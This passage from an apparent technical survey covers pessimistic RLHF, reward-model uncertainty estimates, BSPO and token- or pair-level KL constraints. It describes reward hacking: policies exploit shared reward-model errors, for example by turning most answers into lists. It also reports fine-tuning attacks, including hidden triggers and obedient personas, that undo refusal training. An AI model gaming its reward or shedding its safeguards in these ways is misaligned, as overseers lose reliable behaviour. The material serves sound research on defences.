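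This removes most of the classical guarantee's looseness. The multi-step theorem of Nadjahi and colleagues subtracts two terms from the estimated gain. One accounts for errors in predicting which states the baseline visits, and is zero for a single response. The other is the budget ε times the largest possible total reward, multiplied by

(1 + γ) / ( (1 − γ)² · (1 − κγ) ).

At γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, this factor is 15,600. With a single choice, γ is 0 and the factor is 1. Scholl and colleagues showed that the assumption about κ can fail, but this does no harm when there is only one choice, because errors can't carry over to later steps.

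Developers know one more part of the bound exactly. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conformal Policy Control* that an agent knows how each candidate policy distributes its actions, even though it may not know how the world will respond to them. That leaves e as the only unknown part of the bound for a language model.

Known transitions also make it easier to find a good policy. Jiang and Xie describe an efficient pessimistic algorithm that repeatedly finds the candidate under which the current policy does worst, then improves the policy against that candidate. The guarantee holds for any set of candidate rewards, but the proof fails if the candidates also differ in their transitions.

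Tool use and multi-turn dialogue bring the transition error back, because the model doesn't write the tool's output or the user's reply. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finding a document. If a search tool finds it 90% of the time in the data but the true rate is 80%, the estimated value of using the tool is too high by 0.1, even if the reward estimate is perfect. The new policy also creates new conversations, so the bound averages over histories that may not resemble any in the data.

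*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) says that earlier pessimistic methods for multi-turn preferences can't be implemented, because they require constructing confidence sets for both the rewards and the transitions and then solving a robust MDP over those sets.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) relaxes the data requirement when people judge only whole trajectories. Its guarantees depend on how well the data cover the individual state-action pairs that a good policy visits, which is often a much weaker condition than covering its whole trajectories. In Jiang and Xie's example with one state and two actions, a moderate dataset is enough to evaluate any policy, even though 20 steps allow more than a million action sequences.

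This result is rarely as useful for conversations. If the state is the full transcript, only one history can lead to it, so covering the final state-action pair means covering the whole trajectory. The result is more promising for an agent whose state can be described briefly, such as by the contents of a booking system, because many different conversations could lead to the same state.

### Prompts that never recur

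Counting doesn't work for open-ended prompts, because almost every prompt is new. With a threshold of N∧ = 10, SPIBB would copy the baseline nearly everywhere. The error limit must instead come from a model that generalises from similar prompts and responses, so it is only as reliable as that generalisation.

Theories of preference learning replace counts with an assumption about the form of the reward or policy. Huang and colleagues analyse χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO, and assume that the set of policies available to training contains the ideal regularised policy. The amount of data needed then depends on the logarithm of the number of policies in the set and on how well the reference model's responses cover a good policy.

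This produces a guarantee close to that of safe policy improvement. The reference model covers itself perfectly, so with a suitable penalty strength, the trained policy is worse than the reference model by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof uses differences in reward between the new policy's responses and the reference model's, so the absolute scores don't have to be accurate.

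However, the guarantee covers only average performance. A root-mean-square reward error of 0.1 is compatible with an error of 1 on 1% of prompts and none on the rest, and the bound provides no way to identify those prompts and keep the baseline on them.

Simpler attempts at pessimism can fail even on average. Several groups have added an imitation term to DPO that rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's responses likely. Huang and colleagues prove that adding this term doesn't give the same guarantee unless the set of policies is convex, meaning roughly that it contains every mixture of its members. The set of language models of a fixed size isn't convex.

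### Fresh samples and wrong rewards

The case for staying near the baseline is strongest when a developer can't test new behaviour, but with checkable rewards the developer often can. If there are only 4 observations for a coding problem, the developer can sample another 10,000 solutions and run the unit tests. A policy that moves towards a bad solution will produce that solution, receive a low score and move away again, which uses some computing time but doesn't expose users to the mistake.

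A strict constraint can do harm here because it keeps the policy from generating the responses that would reduce its uncertainty. Jiang and Xie contrast pessimism, which keeps a policy within its existing data, with the optimism that online methods use to encourage exploration. During training with reliable checks, poorly understood responses are often the most useful to try. A constraint may still be worthwhile at deployment, on prompts outside the training set or where no check exists.

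Human preferences fall between these cases. Huang and colleagues note that collecting new feedback during training reduces overoptimisation, but is expensive and often impractical. The problem is still offline for developers who train against a fixed reward model, because they learn nothing new about what people want however many responses they sample.

These bounds don't protect against biased annotators either. The gap between the annotators' judgement and what users need should be included in e, but comparisons contain no information about that gap.

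For the well-measured prompt, always giving B has a guaranteed gain of 0.48. But if annotators like B's confident tone, and this accounts for 1.2 points of its estimated advantage, then B is really worse than A by 0.2 and the policy loses 0.1. Collecting another million comparisons would shrink e and raise the apparent guarantee to nearly 0.50, but the policy would still lose 0.1.

The problem is harder if no single score can describe the preferences. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which the Bradley-Terry model can't represent. A natural goal is then to find a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that in this setting, no algorithm can guarantee success from data that cover only that policy. The data must also cover some competing policies.

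## Can we measure how well a reward model knows a response?

A rule that constrains a language model state by state needs an error limit e(x, y) for responses nobody has rated. Counting can't supply it for open-ended prompts, and a standard reward model outputs only a score. Researchers have tried four substitutes: disagreement between several reward models, distance from the training data in a reward model's internal features, reward heads that output a distribution, and the probability of the response's text under the reward model's training data. All four are fairly easy to compute, but showing that they predict where the score is wrong is much harder, especially for responses a policy has learned to write because they score well.

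### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in their random seeds or in how their training data were resampled. If their scores for a response are far apart, some of the scores must be wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed three ways to combine the scores into one reward. Mean optimisation averages them, worst-case optimisation takes the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average minus k times the variance, where k is an adjustable constant.

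Suppose five reward models score a response 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and −0.7. The mean is 1.5, the lowest score is −0.7, and the variance is 1.525, so the uncertainty-weighted reward at k = 0.5 is 0.74. If the four high scores are mistakes, using the mean still rewards the response. Using the lowest score avoids this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, but it also means that one model's overly low score can give a good response a low reward.

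Hahami and colleagues derived the rule k = 1/(2β). At β = 0.05, k is 10 and the reward is −13.75, far below every member's score. They point out that the formula can overshoot like this when β is small, and that nothing in the ensemble justifies such a low reward. The variance estimate is also poor when the ensemble is small. With five members its typical relative error is 71%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 200 members.

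Bradley-Terry training also leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. If one member adds 3 to every response's score, the variance rises and that member almost never gives the lowest score, even if all five agree on which response is better. A common fix is an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Measuring the spread in each response's advantage over the baseline's response would also work, since the constants cancel.

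Using several full-size reward models takes a lot of memory and computing time, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argued for uncertainty estimates that can be added to a single trained reward model. Other groups keep one shared network and train only a set of small output heads or adapters.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

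The main objection to ensembles is that their members can share an error, in which case their agreement is no evidence that the score is right. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Helping or Herding?* with 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five T5 models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each five times on the same data.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the same source, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. They differed much more on responses selected for high scores. Two models with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

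These differences made ensembles useful. In a summarisation test, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and one whose members also differed in pretraining reached 90%.

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the ensemble's members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists, both with the full ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, although annotators' preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the point where a model is undecided, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate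 in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how disagreement can mislead. Suppose each of n judges gives a score equal to the true quality plus a shared error plus an independent error of its own. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(shared) + Var(own) / n,

expected disagreement = Var(own) · (n − 1) / n.

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. For example, if four judges each have an error variance of 1 and half of it is shared, the average score has an error variance of 0.625 and the disagreement is 0.375. If 90% is shared, the error variance rises to 0.925 while the disagreement falls to 0.075. Measuring confidence by agreement would therefore assign higher confidence to the second ensemble, which is less accurate.

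No statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can distinguish a good response from a bad one that every judge overrates. Adding any amount h to a response's true quality and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Distinguishing the two responses requires outside evidence about quality, such as a program that checks answers or new human ratings.

Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four learned judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Their formula for equally accurate judges puts the average correlation between the judges' errors at about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

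Using judges from different developers doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on the average judgement of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first but declined with longer training, while the ensemble's reward kept increasing. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the optimal policy for the members' average reward, including any bias in that average.

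### Distance in the reward model's features

A reward model first turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the features z, and its last layer then computes the score as a weighted sum, r̂ = θᵀz. One can estimate uncertainty by checking how well the training comparisons cover the part of feature space where a new response lies. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, uses

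H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI, and u(x, y) = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ).

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive setting. Each comparison adds evidence about the direction in which its two responses differ. The confidence width u is small if the new response's features lie along directions with plenty of evidence. The term e(x, y) is some multiple of u.

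This generalises counting. If N comparisons all differ by one unit along the same direction, the width in that direction is 1/√(N + λ). With λ = 1, it is 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.45 for 4. But a new prompt no longer needs comparisons of its own, because comparisons from prompts with similar features also provide evidence.

The formula also gives the uncertainty of the difference between two responses if z_B − z_A replaces z. *RewardUQ* instead bounds a preference by adding the two separate widths, which is more cautious.

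The width also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the weights θ have a normal prior with variance 1/λ. After training, the usual approximation gives them a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹, and u is the standard deviation of the resulting score. A Bayesian linear head therefore gives the same uncertainty as this measure of feature distance. The exact version of H weights each comparison by at most 1/4, and by less when the two scores are far apart. *RewardUQ* omits these comparison weights to save computation. This makes the widths at most about half as large where data are plentiful, so the multiplier must be larger to compensate.

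The formula can only reflect differences that the features capture. If a correct proof and a proof with a subtle mistake have nearly the same features, u will be small for both, no matter how badly the reward model confuses them.

### Heads that predict a distribution

Other reward models are trained to output a distribution of rewards. Some predict a mean and a variance, but that variance mostly describes how much annotators differ. If 60% of people prefer B to A, ten thousand comparisons will establish this precisely, but any one person's choice will still be hard to predict. A state-wise constraint needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that more data would remove.

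*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts quantiles of the reward and adjusts them on held-out data. For each held-out example, it counts how many of the gaps between neighbouring quantiles it must include to cover the observed reward. For 90% coverage with 999 examples, it uses the 900th smallest count. This conformal calibration ensures that, on average, at least 90% of the rewards for new examples from the same source will fall inside their predicted intervals. During policy training, the method treats a wide interval as noise in the reward. However, the guarantee doesn't extend to a policy's responses once training has moved them away from the calibration data.

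Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show that the usual loss functions for training a model to output its own epistemic uncertainty don't reward accurate answers, so a reward model trained this way may not report its uncertainty correctly. Suppose a coin lands heads in 3 of 4 tosses, and a learner can either name one probability of heads or spread its belief over several. Its loss is the average log loss over that belief. Naming exactly 0.75 gives a loss of 0.562 per toss, while splitting the belief evenly between 0.6 and 0.9 gives 0.633. These losses are the same after 7,500 heads in 10,000 tosses. Minimising the loss therefore produces complete certainty in both cases, even though 4 tosses are too few to determine the true probability with any precision.

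More tosses can't correct this, because each toss shows only heads or tails, not how uncertain to be. Bengs and colleagues argue that learning epistemic uncertainty requires a prior. Penalising distance from a broad prior keeps the belief wide after 4 tosses and lets it narrow after 10,000, but the width then depends partly on the prior.

This result doesn't directly apply to ensembles or the Bayesian linear head, which don't learn their uncertainty by minimising such a loss, but both still depend on similar choices. In a direction of feature space with no comparisons, u is proportional to 1/√λ, so the developer's choice of λ, rather than the data, sets the error limit for the least familiar responses.

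### Support in the training data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which checks whether the reward model's training data might contain each token at that point and steers the policy away from tokens that fail the check. BSPO doesn't estimate the size of the reward error.

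Let μ(a | s) be the probability that a response in the training data continues the text s with the token a. Dai and colleagues estimate μ by keeping the language model's original next-token output alongside the reward head and training both on the same data. This adds almost no compute and hardly changes the reward model's accuracy. A token is supported if μ(a | s) is above zero. A response is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token.

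Policy training then uses modified values. Normally, the value Q(s, a) of writing token a is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The rule that recalculates values this way is called the Bellman operator. BSPO's version is

- Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ] if μ(a | s) > 0,
- Q(s, a) = Q_min otherwise,

where s′ is the text with a added, a′ is the policy's next token, and Q_min = r_min / (1 − γ) is the worst total reward possible. Applying the rule repeatedly always leads to the same set of values, whatever the starting values were.

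Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two tokens. One is supported and has a value of 2. The other is unsupported, but the reward model's scores give it a value of 6. The text up to that point would normally have a value of 4, the average of the two. BSPO replaces the 6 with Q_min. If Q_min is −15, the value of the text falls to (2 − 15)/2 = −6.5, so earlier tokens that lead there become less attractive too. Once the policy stops writing the unsupported token, the value rises to 2, the ordinary value for that policy. BSPO therefore doesn't penalise supported text, whereas a KL penalty or an ensemble penalty can lower the reward for responses that the reward model judges correctly.

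### What the improvement theorem covers

Dai and colleagues prove that if each update picks the token with the highest modified value in every state, the policy's reward according to the reward model keeps improving until the policy is the best one that uses only supported tokens. The theorem doesn't cover true reward, so if the reward model overrates a supported response, the policy can converge to that response.

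The proof also assumes exact values and exact updates, which PPO only approximates. It treats the modified values of supported tokens as equal to their ordinary values, which is true only if the policy already avoids unsupported tokens. The first update can therefore lower even the estimated reward.

BSPO also lacks safe policy improvement's guarantee relative to a baseline. If a trusted baseline often writes a token that the reward data never contain, SPIBB would keep the token's probability, but BSPO gives it the worst possible value, much like R-MIN, the classical method that penalises the values of rarely sampled actions. BSPO also treats support as all-or-nothing. In the example of two prompts with 10,000 and 4 observations, both responses are supported on both prompts, so the optimal BSPO policy always answers B. If B is actually worse by 1 on the prompt with 4 observations, the policy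 loses 0.5 there.

### How well support works in practice

A neural network's estimate of μ is never zero, so Dai and colleagues call a token unsupported if its predicted probability is below 0.0001. They set the value of such tokens to −15, and varying this value between −10 and −25 made little difference. Probability thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also worked, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 gave slower improvement.

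To test whether support predicts reward error, they collected the responses a policy wrote during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. A larger "gold" reward model determined the correct winner of each pair. The table shows how often the smaller reward model chose the same winner in three runs with different seeds.

| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
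|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The reward model was about as accurate on supported responses as on its ordinary test set. On unsupported responses, which became more common as training went on, it did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Measuring support therefore gives a useful warning but not a limit on error, since the reward model was still wrong on about a quarter of supported pairs.

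Some of the gap may come from length. If each token has a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, a 500-token response has a 39% chance of containing at least one such token. PPO without a penalty pushed responses towards the maximum length, so its responses may count as unsupported partly because they are long.

In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on 30,000 comparisons labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They then trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, against each reward model. With BSPO, the gold reward rose throughout training at all three sizes and ended higher than with PPO, KL-penalised PPO or ensembles. Most of the other methods overoptimised. Across several KL coefficients, the penalty prevented overoptimisation only when the policy stayed close to the initial model, while BSPO kept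 improving at larger KL divergences.

A separate test used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the gold model. The table shows how often each method's responses beat the initial model's.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

These results favour BSPO, but the comparisons are limited. The GPT-4o test did not include a KL-penalised run. The ensembles had four members that differed only in their random seeds, which was the weaker kind of ensemble in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The models are small and old by 2026 standards.

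BSPO would probably not have prevented the list problem. Since 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, the tokens that start a list should have probabilities far above a threshold of 0.0001. A policy could therefore answer every prompt with a list and stay fully supported. Checking for support catches text that is new to the reward model, but not a large increase in a familiar feature that the reward model slightly overrates. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

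### Calibration on a trained policy's responses

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: ensembles of small heads, ensembles of adapters, random dropout of features, and the Bayesian linear head. It trained them on existing preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. For base models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, predicted preference probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error of the confidence bounds was below 0.01.

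The figure for the bounds measures only how far observed frequencies fall outside them, so an uninformative bound from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score of zero. No method was best in every setting. Starting from a network that was already a good reward model often mattered more than the choice of method, and larger models tended to be more overconfident. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so these results don't show whether the estimates stay accurate once a policy starts to exploit the reward model.

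Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, measured two of the signals, feature distance and ensemble disagreement, on trained policies. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-14B using DPO with β at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, and scored the responses with three small reward models. As β increased, the responses moved closer to the reward-model training data in feature space, but the reward models' average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09. The high-β model's responses would therefore count as the best understood by feature distance but the least understood by disagreement.

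This shows that the signals can conflict, but not which one to trust. The paper covers only three policies and describes the correlation between disagreement and reward error only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". Its measure of feature distance was also cruder than u, because it used only the angle between a response's features and the average features of the training data.

A proper test requires ground truth for the policy's own responses. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) runs such a test on process reward models, which predict whether a partly written solution will end in a correct answer. It samples eight solutions to each question, has the language model continue each one eight times from partway through, and compares the predicted reward with the share of continuations that succeed. With eight continuations, the standard error of each success rate can be as high as 0.18, so the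 comparison is informative only when averaged over many solutions. The test also requires answers that a program can check, and a learned reward is least necessary when such answers are available.

Afrin and Shihab tried to turn this kind of evidence into a guaranteed limit on error, using exact answers to GSM8K problems as one of two measures of quality. With 80 pairs of responses, the estimated variance of the error was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, which made the limit as wide as the whole range of scores. They calculate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

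They also tested whether uncertainty helps to choose among 32 responses. With five judges, they tried taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement, and weighting the judges by their error correlations. None of these methods chose measurably better responses than the plain average. But the test had little power to detect a difference, because the small model that wrote the responses got only 3% right.

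Checking whether a signal separates reliable scores from unreliable ones takes far less data. With 100 newly labelled comparisons in each group, the gap between 75.91% and 58.10% would be about 2.7 standard errors. Developers can therefore use a few hundred new labels to test whether support, disagreement or feature distance helps identify unreliable scores for their own trained policy. That many labels are enough to decide where to be more cautious, but not to certify a value of e(x, y) for any single response.

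## What happens when the constraint varies by token or by prompt?

Developers can vary the penalty without a certified error limit, and several training methods already do so by token, by preference pair or over the course of training. They set its local strength using quantities that are easy to compute, such as a token's position in the text or the reference model's confidence. None of these quantities measures how much evidence supports the estimated reward, so the methods have the form of a state-wise constraint without the reasoning behind safe policy improvement.

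### Why one β acts unevenly

A uniform β doesn't constrain all behaviour equally. The penalty sums log-ratios over every token, and at most tokens the model is only carrying out a decision it has already made.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, work this out for models that check their own answers. They split the output into attempts and decisions about whether to stop or try again. If an output has three attempts of 300 tokens each, the penalty includes 900 log-ratios for the attempts and only three for the decisions. The reward has no such imbalance, because the policy gradient multiplies both parts by the same number. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty constrains how a model writes its attempts much more than how it decides whether to stop.

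A refusal is also a single decision. Suppose the baseline refuses a request with probability 0.99, and training lowers this to 0.01. The KL divergence is 4.5. Shifting 500 choices between two words from 50:50 to 57:43 gives a total KL divergence of 4.9. The penalty for abandoning the refusal is therefore slightly smaller than for a mild change of style over about a page of text.

The experiments fit the theory but don't test this part of it, because none of them varied the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiplication, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating examples that included corrections. On products of three-digit and six-digit numbers, the reinforcement-learning model got 90% right and the imitation model got 49%. As problems got harder, the reinforcement-learning model still retried after 40% to 60% of its wrong answers, while the imitation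 model almost stopped retrying. The claim that decisions are barely constrained is too strong, because in the paper's equations a decision to retry carries the expected penalty for the attempt that follows.

Implementations differ in whether training counts a token's effect on later tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares two gradients. The sequence-level gradient weights each token by its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens, while the token-level gradient uses only the token's own. If an opening word leads to 200 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.05, those tokens add 10 to the word's weight in the sequence-level gradient and nothing in the token-level gradient. Two training runs with the same β can therefore constrain the start of a response very differently.

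### Stronger constraints on the first tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's responses, which determine whether it refuses. Further fine-tuning can quickly undo this. Six gradient steps on harmful data raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's token probabilities changed most at the start of the response.

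Their defence is a supervised fine-tuning loss with a separate strength β_t for each position t. The aligned model is a trusted baseline here, so write it as π0. The loss is

−Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π0(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ),

where y_<t is the text before token t. Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token, multiplied by

w_t = 2σ( −β_t · log(π/π0) ).

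The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more probable than it was under the baseline. When the token is ten times as probable, the weight is 0.89 at β_t = 0.1, 0.48 at β_t = 0.5 and 0.02 at β_t = 2. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They derive the loss from a KL-regularised reward objective in which β_t is the KL coefficient at position t.

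The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first three columns give the rate of harmful answers after three kinds of malicious fine-tuning. The last two give performance after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, measured as accuracy on school mathematics and as word overlap between the model's summaries and reference summaries.

| Constraint | Harmful examples | Obedient persona | Hidden trigger | Mathematics | Summaries |
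|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 79.5% | 90.9% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| β_t = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 39.4% | 51.7% |
| β_t = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 34.8% | 49.8% |
| β_t = 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 42.5% |
| Strong on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 37.4% | 50.1% |

Concentrating the constraint on the first five tokens beat a uniform constraint of 0.5 in every comparison. A uniform constraint of 2 was safer but ruined the model's mathematics score, which had been 25.5% before any fine-tuning. On a second model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the defence cut harmful answers from over 80% to between 2% and 9% without lowering the mathematics score.

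Some of the benefit comes from warming up the learning rate. The constrained runs raised it gradually over the first ten steps, and the unconstrained runs did not. Warm-up matters because every weight starts at 1, so the constraint has no effect until the model has moved away from its starting point. By then, a few large early steps can already have undone the safety training. After the persona attack, the constrained model gave harmful answers 69.6% of the time without warm-up and 8.1% with it.

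On ordinary data, the warm-up accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Fine-tuning on summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4%. Using the constraint and warm-up together lowered it to 3.2%. The rate was 3.8% with the warm-up alone and 23.1% with the constraint alone.

This method uses a token's position as a proxy for risk. The constraint is strongest where a small change does the most harm and where the baseline is trustworthy, so this is the closest of these methods to safe policy improvement. But the constraint doesn't depend on how much evidence supports a change, so it limits a well-supported change to the first word of a response as much as a malicious one.

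The token constraint also relies on safety behaviour being concentrated in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues separately trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, which spread the effect of safety training over later tokens. In tests that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Adding the token constraint to this training didn't consistently improve results.

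*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) constrains particular tokens instead of positions. It compares how much probability a safety-trained model and its base model give each token on harmful questions, and selects the 50 tokens with the largest differences. This can protect a refusal that begins later in the response, but the list depends on the questions used to compile it.

### Weaker constraints where the reference model is unsure

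In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) relaxed the penalty where the reference model was uncertain. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Most of the model's errors came from a few "critical tokens". When copying a number longer than any in its training data, the model sometimes closed the bracket too early instead of writing another comma, and the final answer was then always wrong. The model was much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

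The modified penalty multiplies each token's log-ratio by a power of the reference model's certainty:

β · J(s)^k · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ), where J(s) = (H_max − H(s)) / H_max.

H(s) is the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities. It is zero when one token is certain and reaches its maximum, H_max, when all tokens are equally likely. With the exponent k = 150 used in the main experiment, 86% of the penalty remains at a certainty of 0.999. For the seven-digit model, certainty averaged 0.13 lower on critical tokens than on others. At a certainty of 0.87, less than a billionth of the penalty remains.

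In the main experiment, the modified penalty did clearly better than the standard one, under which the probability of the correct critical token often fell back to its starting value. In a second test with nine random seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 only "slightly" outperformed the standard penalty, with wide error margins, and performance collapsed at 10,000.

Safe policy improvement stays close to the baseline when confidence is low, while Vassoyan and colleagues encourage exploration there. These rules use different kinds of confidence. In SPIBB, confidence depends on whether there are enough data to estimate an action's value. The entropy of the reference model measures only how evenly it spreads its probability, and a model can split its probability evenly between two answers even when thousands of comparisons show which one is better.

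If A and B are the only possible tokens, the reference model splits its probability evenly between them on both the prompt with 10,000 observations and the prompt with 4. J is therefore zero, and there is no penalty on either prompt. The policy then always answers B, even on the prompt with only 4 observations.

The entropy rule can also be too cautious. If the reference model is confidently wrong and the data clearly show it, SPIBB would change the answer, but the entropy-weighted penalty would discourage the correction because it is strongest where the model is confident. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their weight does not account for overconfidence and would ideally also include uncertainty about the model itself.

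Exploration was reasonable in that setting because a program checked every sum. With a fixed, learned reward, removing the penalty at uncertain tokens gives the policy the most freedom where it has to choose between plausible continuations, even when the reward model cannot distinguish good ones from bad.

Later work on reasoning models mostly follows the same direction. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) observes that a small fraction of high-entropy tokens, such as "Once" and "Then", steer the reasoning, while most tokens fill out sentences. *MGE-PO* (2026) gives each token's KL penalty the weight

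w = 1 + α(1 − H/H̄), cut off at zero and at a maximum,

where H is the token's entropy and H̄ the average. At the reported α of 0.2, a fully certain token has a weight of 1.2, a token with twice the average entropy has 0.8, and a token with six times the average has no penalty at all. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also puts stronger KL constraints on low-entropy tokens. Its aim is to keep the policy from losing variety, since those tokens are the most prone to becoming completely predictable.

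*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) does the reverse for supervised fine-tuning. It excludes tokens with high entropy and high KL from the training loss. The model's predictions for these tokens still drifted, because training on the other tokens changes the same network, so the method adds a KL penalty that keeps those predictions close to the base model's. This is closer to SPIBB in effect, but the method still uses entropy to choose which tokens to constrain.

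### A different β for each preference pair

In DPO, β determines how far training moves the policy to fit each preference. For the model to assign a 95% probability to annotators choosing one response over another, the policy-to-reference log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 2.9/β. This difference is 29 at β = 0.1 and 5.9 at β = 0.5, so lowering β for a pair allows the policy to move much further.

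Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, argue that the best value depends on the data. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on pairs of similar quality, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered its win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with a small model's output, making the gap in quality wider, a higher β helped. Their method therefore sets

β = β₀ · [ 1 + α(M − M₀) ],

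where M is the average gap between the chosen and rejected responses in a batch, according to the reward implied by the policy being trained, and M₀ is its running average. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose gap is 1 above average trains at β = 0.15. The method also samples 80% of each batch, favouring pairs with typical gaps.

On a dialogue dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge, combining the varying β with filtering raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 51.5% to 57.1%. The varying β alone raised it to 55.2%. For the 410-million-parameter model, the combination raised the win rate from 26.2% to 30.2%, and filtering alone raised it to 29.0%.

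Setting β separately for each pair worked worse than keeping it fixed. In a mixture with 40% wide-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% with a fixed β, 34.9% with a β for each batch and 16.8% with a β for each pair. Wu and colleagues found that a per-pair β made extreme gaps more extreme, because an outlier changes its own β and then receives a disproportionate update. A state-wise rule can fail in the same way if a noisy estimate sets the local constraint strength and training then changes that estimate.

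In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) found a per-pair rule that works better. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates whether a slightly lower or higher β would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly. It approximates the policy that a nearby β would produce by mixing the next-token scores of the current policy and the reference model, so it doesn't need to train extra models. The pair gets β/(1 + ε) if separation improves steadily as β falls, β/(1 − ε) if it improves steadily as β rises, and the same β otherwise. The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

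For one-token responses, this test has a simple meaning. Let z be the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one under the current policy, and z_ref the same quantity under the reference model. The approximation for the lower β gives log-odds of

z + ε(z − z_ref).

This is above z exactly when the policy already favours the chosen response more than the reference model does. The method therefore loosens the penalty on pairs where training has moved the policy towards the recorded preference, and tightens it where training has moved the policy away. One mislabelled comparison can move the policy as far as a thousand correct ones, and so loosen the penalty just as much.

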